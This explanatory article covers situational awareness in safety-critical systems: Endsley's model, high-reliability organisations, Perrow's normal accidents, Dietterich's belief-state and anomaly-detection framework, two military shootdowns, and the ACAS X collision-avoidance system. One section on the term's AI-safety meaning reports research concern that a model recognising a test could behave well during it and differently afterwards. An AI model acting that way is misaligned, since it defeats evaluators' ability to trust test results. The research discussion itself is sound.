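# Situational awareness in AI systems for high-reliability settings

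## What situational awareness is and how it differs from recognising objects

Situational awareness is an accurate, continuously updated picture of what is happening, what it means for the task and what will happen next. The term comes from military aviation. American fighter crews back from Korea and Vietnam are said to have used it for whatever let a pilot anticipate another pilot's move a fraction of a second early. In the 1990s, human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, applied it to air traffic controllers, anaesthetists, nuclear plant operators and others whose mistakes can kill people. AI systems now do some of this work or share it with people, so engineers also have to ask what such a picture contains and how to tell whether a machine has one.

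### Endsley's three levels

The standard definition of situational awareness comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley and is usually cited to *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). It describes three levels of awareness. Perception is taking in the relevant elements of the surroundings within some stretch of time and space. Comprehension is working out what those elements mean for the task. Projection is predicting how the situation will develop in the near future.

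A driver on a wet street comes up behind a bus at a stop. She perceives that the bus is standing still with its doors open, that the road is shiny and that her speedometer reads 50 kilometres an hour. She comprehends that passengers are getting off, that some of them may want to cross, and that the bus hides the place where they would step out. She then projects what would happen if one of them did. At 50 kilometres an hour she covers about 14 metres a second. If she needs a second to react, and her brakes on the wet surface reduce her speed by 5 metres per second every second, she needs roughly 33 metres to stop. The front of the bus is 30 metres away, so she will hit anyone who steps out now. At 30 kilometres an hour she would need about 15 metres to stop.

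The driver bases her decision to slow down on her situational awareness, but the decision is not part of it. A driver with perfect awareness can still decide badly, and one with no awareness can get past the bus by luck. Endsley also distinguishes situational awareness, which is a state of knowledge, from the process of acquiring it. The three levels do not run strictly from bottom to top, because comprehension can guide perception. For example, a driver who has understood what the bus is doing looks for feet under its front bumper.

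Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on how well operators develop situational awareness. Automation makes this harder because it turns the operator into a monitor, and people are poor at watching a machine that almost always works.

Critics of the concept mainly object that it is circular. An investigator infers that a pilot lost situational awareness because he responded wrongly, then explains the wrong response by the loss of awareness. Defenders answer that measures of awareness can be checked by how well they predict performance, and a meta-analysis did find a strong link. But it included only positive, statistically significant correlations, which all but guarantees that result. The objection therefore has some force, and investigators can avoid the circularity by assessing the pilot's understanding of the situation separately from the outcome. This may be easier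 with software than with pilots, if the logs record what the system estimated at each moment.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Endsley's theory concerns the individual operator, while other researchers in a related field studied how whole organisations keep such a picture. The study of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by the organisational psychologist Karl Weick, started from organisations that had every opportunity to fail but had not. They chose the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and a Californian utility, Pacific Gas and Electric. They relied on long observation because they knew too little to write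 a useful questionnaire at the start.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes an aircraft carrier that replaces almost its entire crew about every forty months, and on which nobody knows every task that safe flying requires. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not penalise the sailor for being wrong.

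In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this research into five practices. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who later applied them to AI, sums them up in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), and other summaries fill in the detail:

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff study every known failure and every near miss, an event that ended safely but would have ended badly had conditions or actions differed slightly. They take a long quiet spell as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 work, mentions a sailor who reported a lost tool. The report grounded all aircraft, and he received a commendation.
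- Reluctance to simplify interpretations. The organisation keeps people of different backgrounds on hand, so that any odd event gets more than one explanation. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, according to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a digest of a later book by Weick and Sutcliffe, staff remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way in which the plant could fail.
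- Sensitivity to operations. People keep close track of what the system is doing at this moment.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams practise being surprised. They recombine familiar procedures in new ways and form ad hoc groups around problems that no plan foresaw.
- Under-specification of structures, which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed deference to expertise. Decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

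Situational awareness is part of the practice called sensitivity to operations. Traficom describes this practice almost in Endsley's terms, saying that the organisation spends resources so that people can see what is happening, comprehend what it means and project it into the near future. The accounts differ on who has to do this. Dietterich describes a small group that holds deep situational awareness at all times, while Traficom says everyone, at every level, works to maintain it. The Field Guide describes a shared "bubble" of awareness that the crew holds collectively and with effort. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If nobody on a carrier can know every task, the full picture has to consist of many partial ones, and it helps to give a few people the job of fitting them together.

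Dietterich gives that small group the job of continually checking whether the known inputs explain the system's behaviour or whether something else is at work. Suppose the temperature in a cooling loop rises. If an operator has just throttled the flow, the rise is expected. If nobody has changed anything, the operators' understanding of the plant is missing something, even though every gauge may be reading correctly. They can't discover this by reading each gauge carefully on its own; they have to compare the readings with what they expected.

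The habit is hard to keep. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe describe how ordinary companies act on a first impression and then look only for evidence that confirms it, so they overlook weak signs of trouble. They recommend watching operations from minute to minute and constantly reassessing the situation.

The five practices are popular, but how much they explain is uncertain. Roberts concedes that most studies start with organisations the researchers already consider reliable and then examine what those organisations do. This design cannot show how many accident-prone organisations do the same things. She also notes that researchers have never agreed on a definition of their subject, and regrets that the label has become a marketing term.

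### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had come to a much bleaker view before the Berkeley group began. It grew out of a paper he wrote on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that complexity and tight coupling make a system dangerous. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's summary of the book, defines a system as complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action, and as tightly coupled when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time.

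In a system with both properties, small failures interact in ways no designer expected, and the effects spread faster than anyone can understand them. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where this happens even though everyone tries very hard to play safe. "Normal" refers to the nature of the system, and such accidents may be rare. Backup equipment does not solve the problem, because it adds complexity. If a system has enough potential for catastrophe and cannot be broken into independent modules, Perrow would abandon it.

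This directly challenges the idea that awareness prevents accidents. If nobody can foresee an interaction, even the most current picture of the situation will omit it, and if the process moves faster than people can respond, a correct picture comes too late. The Field Guide reports the 1999 work's answer that attentive organisations come to understand more of the complexity, and that they loosen the coupling by interrupting the technology instead of just enduring its effects.

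Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), think that both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers misdescribe the systems they argue about. Perrow classes aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners have a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He puts manufacturing in his safest quadrant, but oil refineries and chemical plants often have accidents. The Berkeley researchers admired air traffic control for coping with tight coupling, but engineers had designed it to be loosely coupled. The airspace is divided into separate sectors with controlled handovers between them, and aircraft fly far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it does harm.

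Leveson and colleagues concede Perrow's point about backups. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second O-ring as a backup to the first, but when the first failed, it caused the second to fail too. Managers had also judged a cold-weather launch safe partly because there was a backup.

Perrow is also somewhat inconsistent in how he uses his category. In the 2012 essay he denies that the Fukushima meltdown was a normal accident, because the utility had ignored warnings, but the abstract of his *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents* uses Fukushima to illustrate what normal accidents produce. Investigators can nearly always find someone who neglected safety, so a theory restricted to accidents in which no one was at fault is hard to test. His two properties withstand the criticism better than his verdict on whole industries. Leveson and her colleagues treat coupling as something that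 engineers choose, within limits, and that choice determines how much awareness can help. For example, the driver behind the bus gains little from a perfect projection if she makes it at 50 kilometres an hour and 30 metres away.

### What a perception task leaves out

Much of the progress in machine vision has come from perception tasks, in which a system turns a given input, such as an image, into a label, box or outline that a tester scores against a known answer. These tasks are narrower than the first level of Endsley's model of situational awareness, which is also called perception. At that level, a driver, for example, has to decide where to look, and the speedometer matters as much as the street.

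For a photograph of the bus, the correct output from an image-recognition program is a box around the vehicle labelled "bus". A program could get this right in a million photographs and still lack most of the driver's situational awareness.

A program could recognise every object in view and still lack memory. Suppose two children got off the bus ten seconds ago and walked round to the front, out of the camera's view. A driver who watched them go would still allow for them, but a program that handles each camera frame separately would lose track of them. Its recognition score wouldn't drop, because the answer key for the latest frame doesn't include the children either.

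People can infer things that are out of sight as well as remember them. A driver who arrives too late to see anyone get off should still allow for a person in front of the bus, because buses let people off at stops. Her picture of the scene then includes a rough likelihood that someone she has never seen is there. An answer key that lists only the visible objects would leave this possible person out.

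Situational awareness also involves understanding what objects mean for the task. In a simple count of objects found, missing a litter bin lowers the score as much as missing a child. The same bus is a hazard to someone driving past but irrelevant to someone parked across the road, because they are trying to do different things, and a photograph of the bus doesn't show what those things are.

The picture also has to cover the system's own condition and the people around it. The 33 metres the driver needs depend on her tyres and how alert she is. An automated car would need to track whether a lens is dirty, whether a sensor is failing, and whether the person in the driving seat is watching the road or believes the car is doing it.

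The hardest requirement is for a system to notice when its understanding of the situation is wrong. A benchmark has an answer key that exposes errors afterwards, but on the street the only warning may be that events do not go as expected. For example, a driver may assume that a stopped bus is letting people off, only for it to pull out in front of her. Many recognition programs attach a confidence figure to each label, and developers can check how well those figures match the real rate of error. But each figure applies to one label for one input, so it does not show whether the system has correctly understood how the objects in a scene relate, which it can get wrong even when every label is correct.

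Learned systems can do far more than recognise objects. The driverless cars of 2026 track objects from moment to moment and predict where they will go, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) keep notes, test their own work and change their plans. Recognising objects and maintaining situational awareness are different kinds of task, though the same neural network may be good at both. A high score on a perception task is therefore evidence about that task only, and each of the other abilities needs its own test.

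### The second meaning of the term

In AI safety research, "situational awareness" often refers instead to a language model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running, including whether someone is testing it. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) divide this knowledge into five levels. At the first, a model can identify itself as an AI. At the second, it can tell one context from another, such as a safety evaluation from ordinary use. At the third, it understands how its developers trained it. At the fourth, it reasons about what its answers will mean for its own future, and at the fifth, it predicts its own behaviour. They judge that the leading models have a firm grasp of the first level and an emerging grasp of the second.

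Safety engineers in aviation regard more situational awareness as better. Sahoo and colleagues treat it as a danger in AI models, because a model that can recognise a test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Researchers now check whether models can tell when they are being tested for this reason. Sahoo and colleagues also argue that better reasoning will increase situational awareness, since rules of inference work as well on premises about the model as on premises about chemistry. This is plausible, but the argument rests on the nature of logic and does not measure how fast situational awareness increases as reasoning improves.

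Even AI researchers use the term differently. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses "situational awareness" only for accurately representing the external environment and anticipating its future states, which is close to Endsley's definition. It classes a model's knowledge of its own identity and limits as self-awareness, and its monitoring of its own thinking as metacognition.

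The two meanings of situational awareness overlap when the situation includes the system itself. A machine that tracks its own faults, its limits and the people supervising it has some of the information a model could use to infer that it is being tested. The meanings are otherwise distinct. A collision-avoidance system needs the positions of other aircraft but doesn't need the information that it is an AI, and a language model may correctly detect a test yet still misinterpret the task.

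## Dietterich's specification for a reliable AI system

Dietterich wants AI systems and the teams that use them to adopt the five practices of high-reliability organisations. His 2018 paper argues for this in prose, and the mathematics is in the slides of a talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*. The talk turns the practices into four tasks for a machine: maintain situational awareness, detect anomalies and near misses, explain them, and improvise ways around them. He assumes throughout that every system can fail in ways nobody has seen yet.

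### The belief state

For Dietterich, maintaining situational awareness means keeping a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything observed so far. A state is a description of whatever matters for the task. The system never sees the state directly. It gets readings, which depend on the state but contain errors, and it works through the same loop each time a reading arrives:

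1. Hold a belief P(sₜ), which gives the probability of each state s at time t before the new reading.
2. Collect the observation oₜ.
3. Update the belief by Bayes' rule: P(sₜ | oₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ)
4. Choose an action aₜ.
5. Predict the next state: P(sₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) = Σ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · P(sₜ | oₜ), summed over every state sₜ

The upright bar means "given", and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In step 3, P(oₜ | sₜ) is the sensor model, the assumed probability of each observation in each state of the world. The system multiplies the two terms for every state, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In step 5, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the dynamics model, the assumed probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. Because the present state is uncertain, the system predicts the next state from each possible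 present state and weights the results by how probable that present state is. The prediction becomes the starting belief for the next round.

Suppose a valve that should be open has a 0.01 probability of being stuck shut. A sensor flags a stuck valve 90% of the time and a working valve 5% of the time. The probability that the valve is stuck and flagged is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability that it is working and flagged is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. If the sensor flags the valve, the probability that it is stuck is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. The flag is probably a false alarm, because working valves are so much more common than stuck ones.

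The prediction depends on what the system does next. If it waits, and valves neither stick nor come free between readings, the probability stays at 0.15. If it works the valve back and forth, and this frees half of all stuck valves, the probability falls to about 0.08.

Suppose it waits, and the sensor raises another flag. Now the products are 0.9 × 0.154 and 0.05 × 0.846, and the probability of a stuck valve rises to about 0.77. This holds only if the two flags are independent given the valve's state, so that an error in one reading doesn't make an error in the other more likely. If dirt on the sensor caused the first false flag, it will probably cause the next one too, so the second flag adds almost no evidence.

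Most real systems have far too many states to list, so engineers use shortcuts. A Kalman filter keeps only a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. A particle filter keeps a large set of possible states and drops those that fit the readings badly. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, bases its advice to pilots on a belief state.

The loop covers much of Endsley's model, since the update interprets what the system perceives and the prediction step is projection. But neither formula represents what a state means for the task. A utility function adds this by scoring how good or bad each state is.

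### Measuring surprise

The same models tell the system how probable a reading was before it arrived. Dietterich's anomaly score is the negative logarithm of that probability:

−log P(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ), where P(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) = Σ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) · P(sₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ), summed over every state sₜ₊₁

With natural logarithms, a reading with a probability of 1 scores 0, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. The first flag on the valve had a probability of 0.0585 and scores 2.84. The second scores only 1.71, because the first had raised its probability to 0.18. If the sensor had not flagged the valve at the first reading, that reading would have scored 0.06.

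The 0.0585 is also the divisor in Bayes' rule. Dividing by it removes the information about how improbable the reading was under all the states taken together, which the anomaly score preserves. A system that only updates its beliefs therefore cannot detect when all its explanations are poor.

Suppose the valve works, but a rag has blocked the pipe upstream. The sensor flags a stuck valve when flow is low, so it now raises a flag at every reading. The system's list has only two states, "valve stuck" and "nothing wrong", and both are false. The system calculates their probabilities as before, getting 0.15 and 0.85 after one flag, 0.77 and 0.23 after two, and 0.98 and 0.02 after three. The division always makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The blocked pipe gets no probability, however many readings the system takes, because it was never on the list.

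The anomaly score doesn't expose the error here, because it falls as the system settles on the wrong explanation. For the first four flags it is 2.84, 1.71, 0.36 and 0.12. Looking at the whole run would help a little. A stuck valve should go unflagged one time in ten, so forty flags in a row have a probability of only about 1.5% even if the valve is stuck. A pressure gauge between the rag and the valve would reveal the problem much faster, because the score would jump when the gauge showed a lower pressure than either listed state predicts.

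One remedy is to add a catch-all state for "something else is wrong", but that state also needs a sensor model, and nobody knows what readings an unknown fault will produce. Dereszynski and Dietterich (2012) faced this problem with thermometers at weather stations. Because the set of possible faults is unbounded, they used a very general fault model instead of modelling each fault, and concentrated on modelling normal temperatures accurately. They hoped that a temperature improbable under the normal model would raise the estimated probability of a fault. This method can detect that something is wrong without identifying the fault.

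### Near misses

Some of the most useful warnings are unsurprising. For example, a driver passes a stopped bus at 50 kilometres an hour and nobody steps out. This happens so often that its anomaly score is close to zero.

Dietterich defines a near miss mathematically. Running the dynamics model forward from k steps earlier, with a small change to the state sₜ₋ₖ or the action aₜ₋ₖ, gives an alternative present state, sₜ′. The event was a near miss if the utility of this alternative is much lower than that of the actual present state sₜ, or U(sₜ′) ≪ U(sₜ). For the driver, the change might be a passenger stepping off the kerb 30 metres ahead. The driver could not have stopped in time, so her uneventful drive was a near miss. At 30 kilometres an hour, the same change would only have made her brake.

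The definition of a near miss doesn't specify how small the change must be or how much worse the result, so depending on the limits chosen, every drive past a bus could count as one, or hardly any. Applying it also requires a causal model, as Dietterich points out, because the alternative course of events never happened and so isn't in any log. If the dynamics model incorrectly predicts how people leave buses, the rerun will be wrong as well.

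Dietterich describes existing detectors as much cruder. They check whether a reading is out of range or whether two aircraft or cars have come closer than a fixed minimum. He wants systems that model how others will behave and project the situation many steps ahead, so that they can prevent near misses as well as count them. In 2021 he still marked near-miss detection as needing research. *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) lists it among the subjects with progress to report since 2016. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) puts it under safety as control, together with detecting when a system has left its operational design domain, the conditions for which its makers designed and approved it.

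### Finding the broken sensor

An anomaly score shows that something doesn't fit, but someone still has to find the cause. Dietterich's main example comes from the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO), a network of more than 500 automatic weather stations with a goal of 20,000. Its sensors fail in ways engineers wouldn't think to list. *Toward automated quality control for hydro-meteorological weather station data* (Dietterich and Tematelewo, 2020) shows one station infested with ants and another with wasps in the wind gauge.

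Temperature and relative humidity normally move in opposite directions. If a station reports a combination that almost never occurs, one of its two sensors is probably broken, but the combination alone doesn't show which. Dietterich's method, SENSOR-DX, examines the data in several "views", such as a single sensor over time, two sensors at the same moment, or a station's readings against the values expected from neighbouring stations. It gives each view an anomaly score, then searches for the set of working and broken sensors that best explains all the scores together. If the combination is odd but the temperature record looks normal, the humidity sensor is the more likely fault. Dietterich writes on his slide that it "must be broken", which is too strong, because a thermometer that reads three degrees too high can still produce a smooth and plausible record. The comparison with neighbouring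 stations is meant to catch such errors.

An isolation forest produces the scores by measuring how few random cuts through the data are needed to separate a point from the rest. It performed best of the eight published anomaly detectors that Dietterich and his colleagues compared. SENSOR-DX also takes into account that a broken sensor usually stays broken until a technician comes, and that a technician may break one. Four sensors, each labelled working or broken once an hour, have 2⁹⁶ possible combinations in a day, which is too many to check. So the program starts by assuming that all the sensors work, makes whichever single change improves the explanation most, and repeats this until no single change helps.

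The method partly avoids the problem of unknown faults because it models how anomaly scores behave when a sensor breaks, rather than the readings themselves. But there were too few real faults to learn even this, so Dietterich and Tematelewo inserted artificial ones (flat lines, spikes and constant offsets). They tested SENSOR-DX on two years of data from four stations in Oklahoma, using the same three kinds of artificial fault and nothing like the wasps. For the same share of faults found, it raised fewer false alarms than a method that checks each sensor separately, though they expected the false alarm rate to remain quite high.

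Later work on the network addressed blocked rain gauges, which are harder to detect because they report zero, the most common correct reading. A program therefore has to compare each gauge with others nearby. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) tested four existing methods, which did well when the faulty gauges were scattered at random but struggled with large clusters, such as a dust storm might cause. This is the independence problem from the valve example on a larger scale. Ten neighbouring gauges that all report zero look like strong evidence of a dry day, but one storm may have blocked them all. Tematelewo designed three methods that analyse the whole network at once, and two of them detected clustered faults better than the existing methods.

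The program may also flag a sensor that is correctly reporting extreme weather. The TAHMO team therefore planned a further check, according to the abstract of a 2019 talk at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The check would look for extreme weather across the region that could explain the flagged sensors' readings.

### What the system must sense and share

Dietterich requires an AI system to have enough sensors to track the state of the world (including other agents), the system it controls, and its human team. He notes that an aircraft autopilot typically has no information about what air traffic control has just told the pilots, so the co-pilot has to keep entering new waypoints by hand. This takes the most attention in heavy traffic, when the co-pilot can least spare it.

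People and machine must also establish a shared mental model, an understanding of the situation, and of each other's part in it, that they have in common. Dietterich breaks this down into several requirements:

- The AI system reasons about what its users know and don't know, and chooses what to tell them accordingly.
- The users have a good idea of what the system currently believes about the situation.
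- The system can explain those beliefs.
- Designers take great care over the user interface, so that hundreds of unimportant alarms don't bury the one that matters.

*(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021) adds that people must know which version of the system they are using and when its developers last retrained it. An operator who has learned how one version behaves can be wrong about how the next one will.

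In principle, the belief state can include the human team. The system could hold a probability that the pilot has noticed the ice on the wings, and update it when she turns on the de-icing. But it would need a sensor model for people, and it is harder to estimate how often a pilot who answers "roger" has misunderstood than how often a well-tested valve sensor fails. Dietterich's 2018 paper goes further, proposing that AI systems monitor their teams for complacency, overconfidence and hubris, and have the power to halt operations. A hubris detector would presumably raise many false alarms, and a halt can itself be dangerous, for example during surgery.

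In the same paper, Dietterich also says that buyers should not use AI where the people around it can't form a reliable organisation. His example is facial recognition by the South Wales Police. In 15 deployments, it found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alerts were wrong. Officers at a public event could still use it safely if someone checked every alert, but a single officer with a body camera has no time to check an alert when facing a person who may be armed.

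### Two shootdowns

Dietterich cites two military accidents to show what happens when people and machines don't share an understanding of the situation. The official inquiries support his general point but differ from his slides on important details.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Dietterich's slides attribute the mistaking of the airliner for an attacker to both the crew and Aegis, the ship's air-defence system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the data in Aegis were correct and showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. One operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds, picked up a military code, possibly from a plane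 on the ground, and assigned it to the airliner. Another reported that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed this on without checking his own console, and the captain's large screens could not show altitude. The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner.

The investigation concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. The American military was investigating itself, and its most senior officer put the main blame on Iran, but the finding about Aegis rests on recorded data and reflects badly on the crew. Aegis's data gave an accurate picture of the situation, which the team failed to use. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which Dietterich cites, the Navy afterwards adopted the practices of high-reliability organisations on its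 Aegis cruisers.

Dietterich's other case is a British Tornado jet that an American Patriot missile battery shot down, killing both crew members. He places it in the Gulf War and writes that the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), it happened on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, and the system mistook the jet for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on missile designs from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its base without answering the battery's identification signal. Its transponder had failed, most likely because it lost power without triggering a cockpit warning.

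The slides are right that communications were poor and that the crew trusted the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the machine. But Dietterich describes them as a new crew on unfamiliar equipment, while the British board called them fully trained. Their training covered recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that Patriot systems in Iraq had too much autonomy.

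In the terms of Dietterich's loop, the Patriot had a bad sensor model. A missing reply is strong evidence of an enemy only if friendly transponders almost never fail. No general rule about trust would have served both crews, because the *Vincennes* crew should have trusted their system more and the Patriot crew less. Each crew needed to know what its system had concluded and from what evidence.

### The grades

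Dietterich graded the state of the art on each of his four tasks, first for an AI system on its own and then for an AI system working with a human team. He gave the same grades in the undated talk and in 2021.

| Task | AI system alone | AI system with human team |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining situational awareness | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining anomalies and near misses | D | D |
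| Improvising solutions | F | D |

The grades are one expert's judgement, each justified in a few words. The B reflects the difficulty of data with very many dimensions, such as video, where the system must first discover what the states are and how they change. Explanation gets a D in both cases because there are "only basic techniques". Teams get a C for situational awareness because of poor interfaces and communication. They improvise better than machines alone because planning programs let a person edit a plan while the software checks it against the constraints.

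The A rests on methods that Dietterich calls mature, such as Kalman filters and particle filters, which are very good at combining data from many sensors into a probability distribution over states. This seems fair for an aircraft in flight, because physicists know how aircraft move and engineers can measure a radar's error.

These methods take the list of states, the sensor model and the dynamics model as given. In the case of the blocked pipe, the system carried out every step of the update correctly and still became 98% sure of something false. Dietterich's A is therefore for calculation. Situational awareness also includes noticing when the system's picture of the situation is wrong, and he grades much of that ability separately, and lower, under detecting and explaining anomalies. He has raised the problem himself. ITU's *Can AI be made trustworthy?*, an account of a webinar he gave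 in 2021, quotes him as asking "how do we diagnose unknown failures?" His slides list possible causes a system would have to consider, including an outside agent that nobody knew about, a sensor that was never adequate, and a pipe or valve that has changed the system itself. The weakness in his table is mainly the label on its top row, which a reader could easily take to cover more than it does.

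Neural networks can now learn states and dynamics from data, so people don't have to list them by hand. This is especially helpful for video, but a learned model can also assign almost no probability to something that wasn't in its training data. Dietterich's F for improvising is the most outdated of his grades. He gave it before there were AI agents that change their plans when something fails, and it would be hard to defend today.

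## ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) comes about as close as any real system to Dietterich's loop of belief, prediction and action. It estimates another aircraft's position and motion, and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off if the two aircraft are about to come too close. Its developers want it to replace TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large airliners carry worldwide. Both systems are a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed to keep aircraft apart.

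### TCAS II and its rules

The US Congress made TCAS compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. TCAS II sends out radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. If one of them looks like a threat, the pilots first hear a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", so that they look for it. If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory, which orders a vertical manoeuvre. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how TCAS chooses one:

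1. Extend both flight paths in straight lines, and calculate the time to closest approach and the distance between the aircraft at that point.
2. If both are small, simulate a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds.
3. Pick the direction that gives more separation.
4. Pick the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough.

TCAS projects one future for each manoeuvre, although radar recordings show that pilots often don't behave as it assumes. Engineers compensated with many special rules and thresholds, which made the logic hard to change (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*). In 2002, two airliners were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction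 to descend. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other crew, and the aircraft collided. Engineers later changed TCAS to handle that particular case.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its developers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties, and a computer works out the best advisory for every situation before any aircraft takes off.

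The simplified version that Kochenderfer and his colleagues plot describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft and the time until a possible collision. The system must also keep track of its last advisory, because changing direction carries a penalty. Dividing each variable into small steps gives as many as 10 million states. The dynamics model gives the probability of each next state, taking into account that pilots may respond to an advisory quickly, slowly or not at all. A near midair collision carries a very large penalty and an advisory a small one, with extra penalties for reversing the advisory or demanding a steeper climb.

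The table holds the expected cost Q of each advisory a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over every next state s′

C(s, a) is the immediate cost, and V(s′) is the lowest Q available in the next state. Calculating Q requires V, so the program starts at the moment of the possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards. This method is called dynamic programming.

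Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 10 per step. Two aircraft are at the same altitude one step before they meet. If the pilots do nothing, the aircraft stay level with each other 80% of the time, so the expected penalty is 800. If the system advises a climb, which fails to take effect 20% of the time, the expected penalty is 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210. The program records the lower figure, 210, as the penalty for that state.

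The calculation then moves back one step. Doing nothing there leads to the 210 state 80% of the time. Otherwise the aircraft drift slightly apart, into a state where one more advisory, with a penalty of 10, keeps them clear. The average penalty is 0.8 × 210 + 0.2 × 10 = 170. Climbing immediately gives an average of 10 + 0.2 × 210 + 0.8 × 10 = 60, so the early climb has the better score in the table. The real calculation covers more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, without listing them. In 2012 it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

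In flight, the system updates its belief state once a second, by the kind of loop that Dietterich describes. It then averages the table's costs over that belief and picks the advisory with the lowest result:

Σ P(s | o) · Q(s, a), summed over every state s

For example, the other aircraft might have a 90% chance of being 600 feet above and a 10% chance of being 100 feet above. At 600 feet, the penalty is 0 for giving no alert and 5 for "descend". At 100 feet, the penalties are 100 and 10. Weighted by probability, the average penalty is 10 for no alert and 5.5 for "descend", so the pilots hear "descend" even though there is probably no danger. With better sensors, the probabilities might be 99% and 1%. The averages would then be 1 for no alert and 5.05 for "descend", and the system would give no alert. More certain position estimates can therefore reduce false alarms without any change to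 the table.

The averaging is an approximation. The program calculates each cost as though the system will know the exact state from then on, so it can underestimate the cost of waiting.

Some of the resulting behaviour surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still some way apart, ACAS X may delay its alert until it is clearer which will end up higher, because an early choice could be wrong and have to be reversed.

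The developers of ACAS X fitted its models to radar data, but they chose the variables and penalties themselves and calculated its lookup table from those choices. People often describe the system as using machine learning, which leaves out how much of it was designed by hand.

### The evidence from simulation

To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 encounters that had set off TCAS alerts. Near midair collisions are too rare to measure this way, so they also generated artificial encounters from statistical models of the airspace. They report that collision risk was 47% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. TCAS reduced the probability of a near midair collision to 0.0896 of its value with no system, and ACAS X reduced it to 0.0480. The paper also gives the safety improvement as 54%, which appears to be the share of TCAS's risk that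 remains with ACAS X.

They report 40% fewer alerts overall, though the counts in their chart fall by only about a third. The largest reductions came in routine situations that often set off TCAS. ACAS X gave 56% fewer alerts when two aircraft deliberately passed 500 feet apart vertically, and 78% fewer when they passed 1,000 feet apart. But it gave over a third more alerts than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because its developers had not included such approaches in the model.

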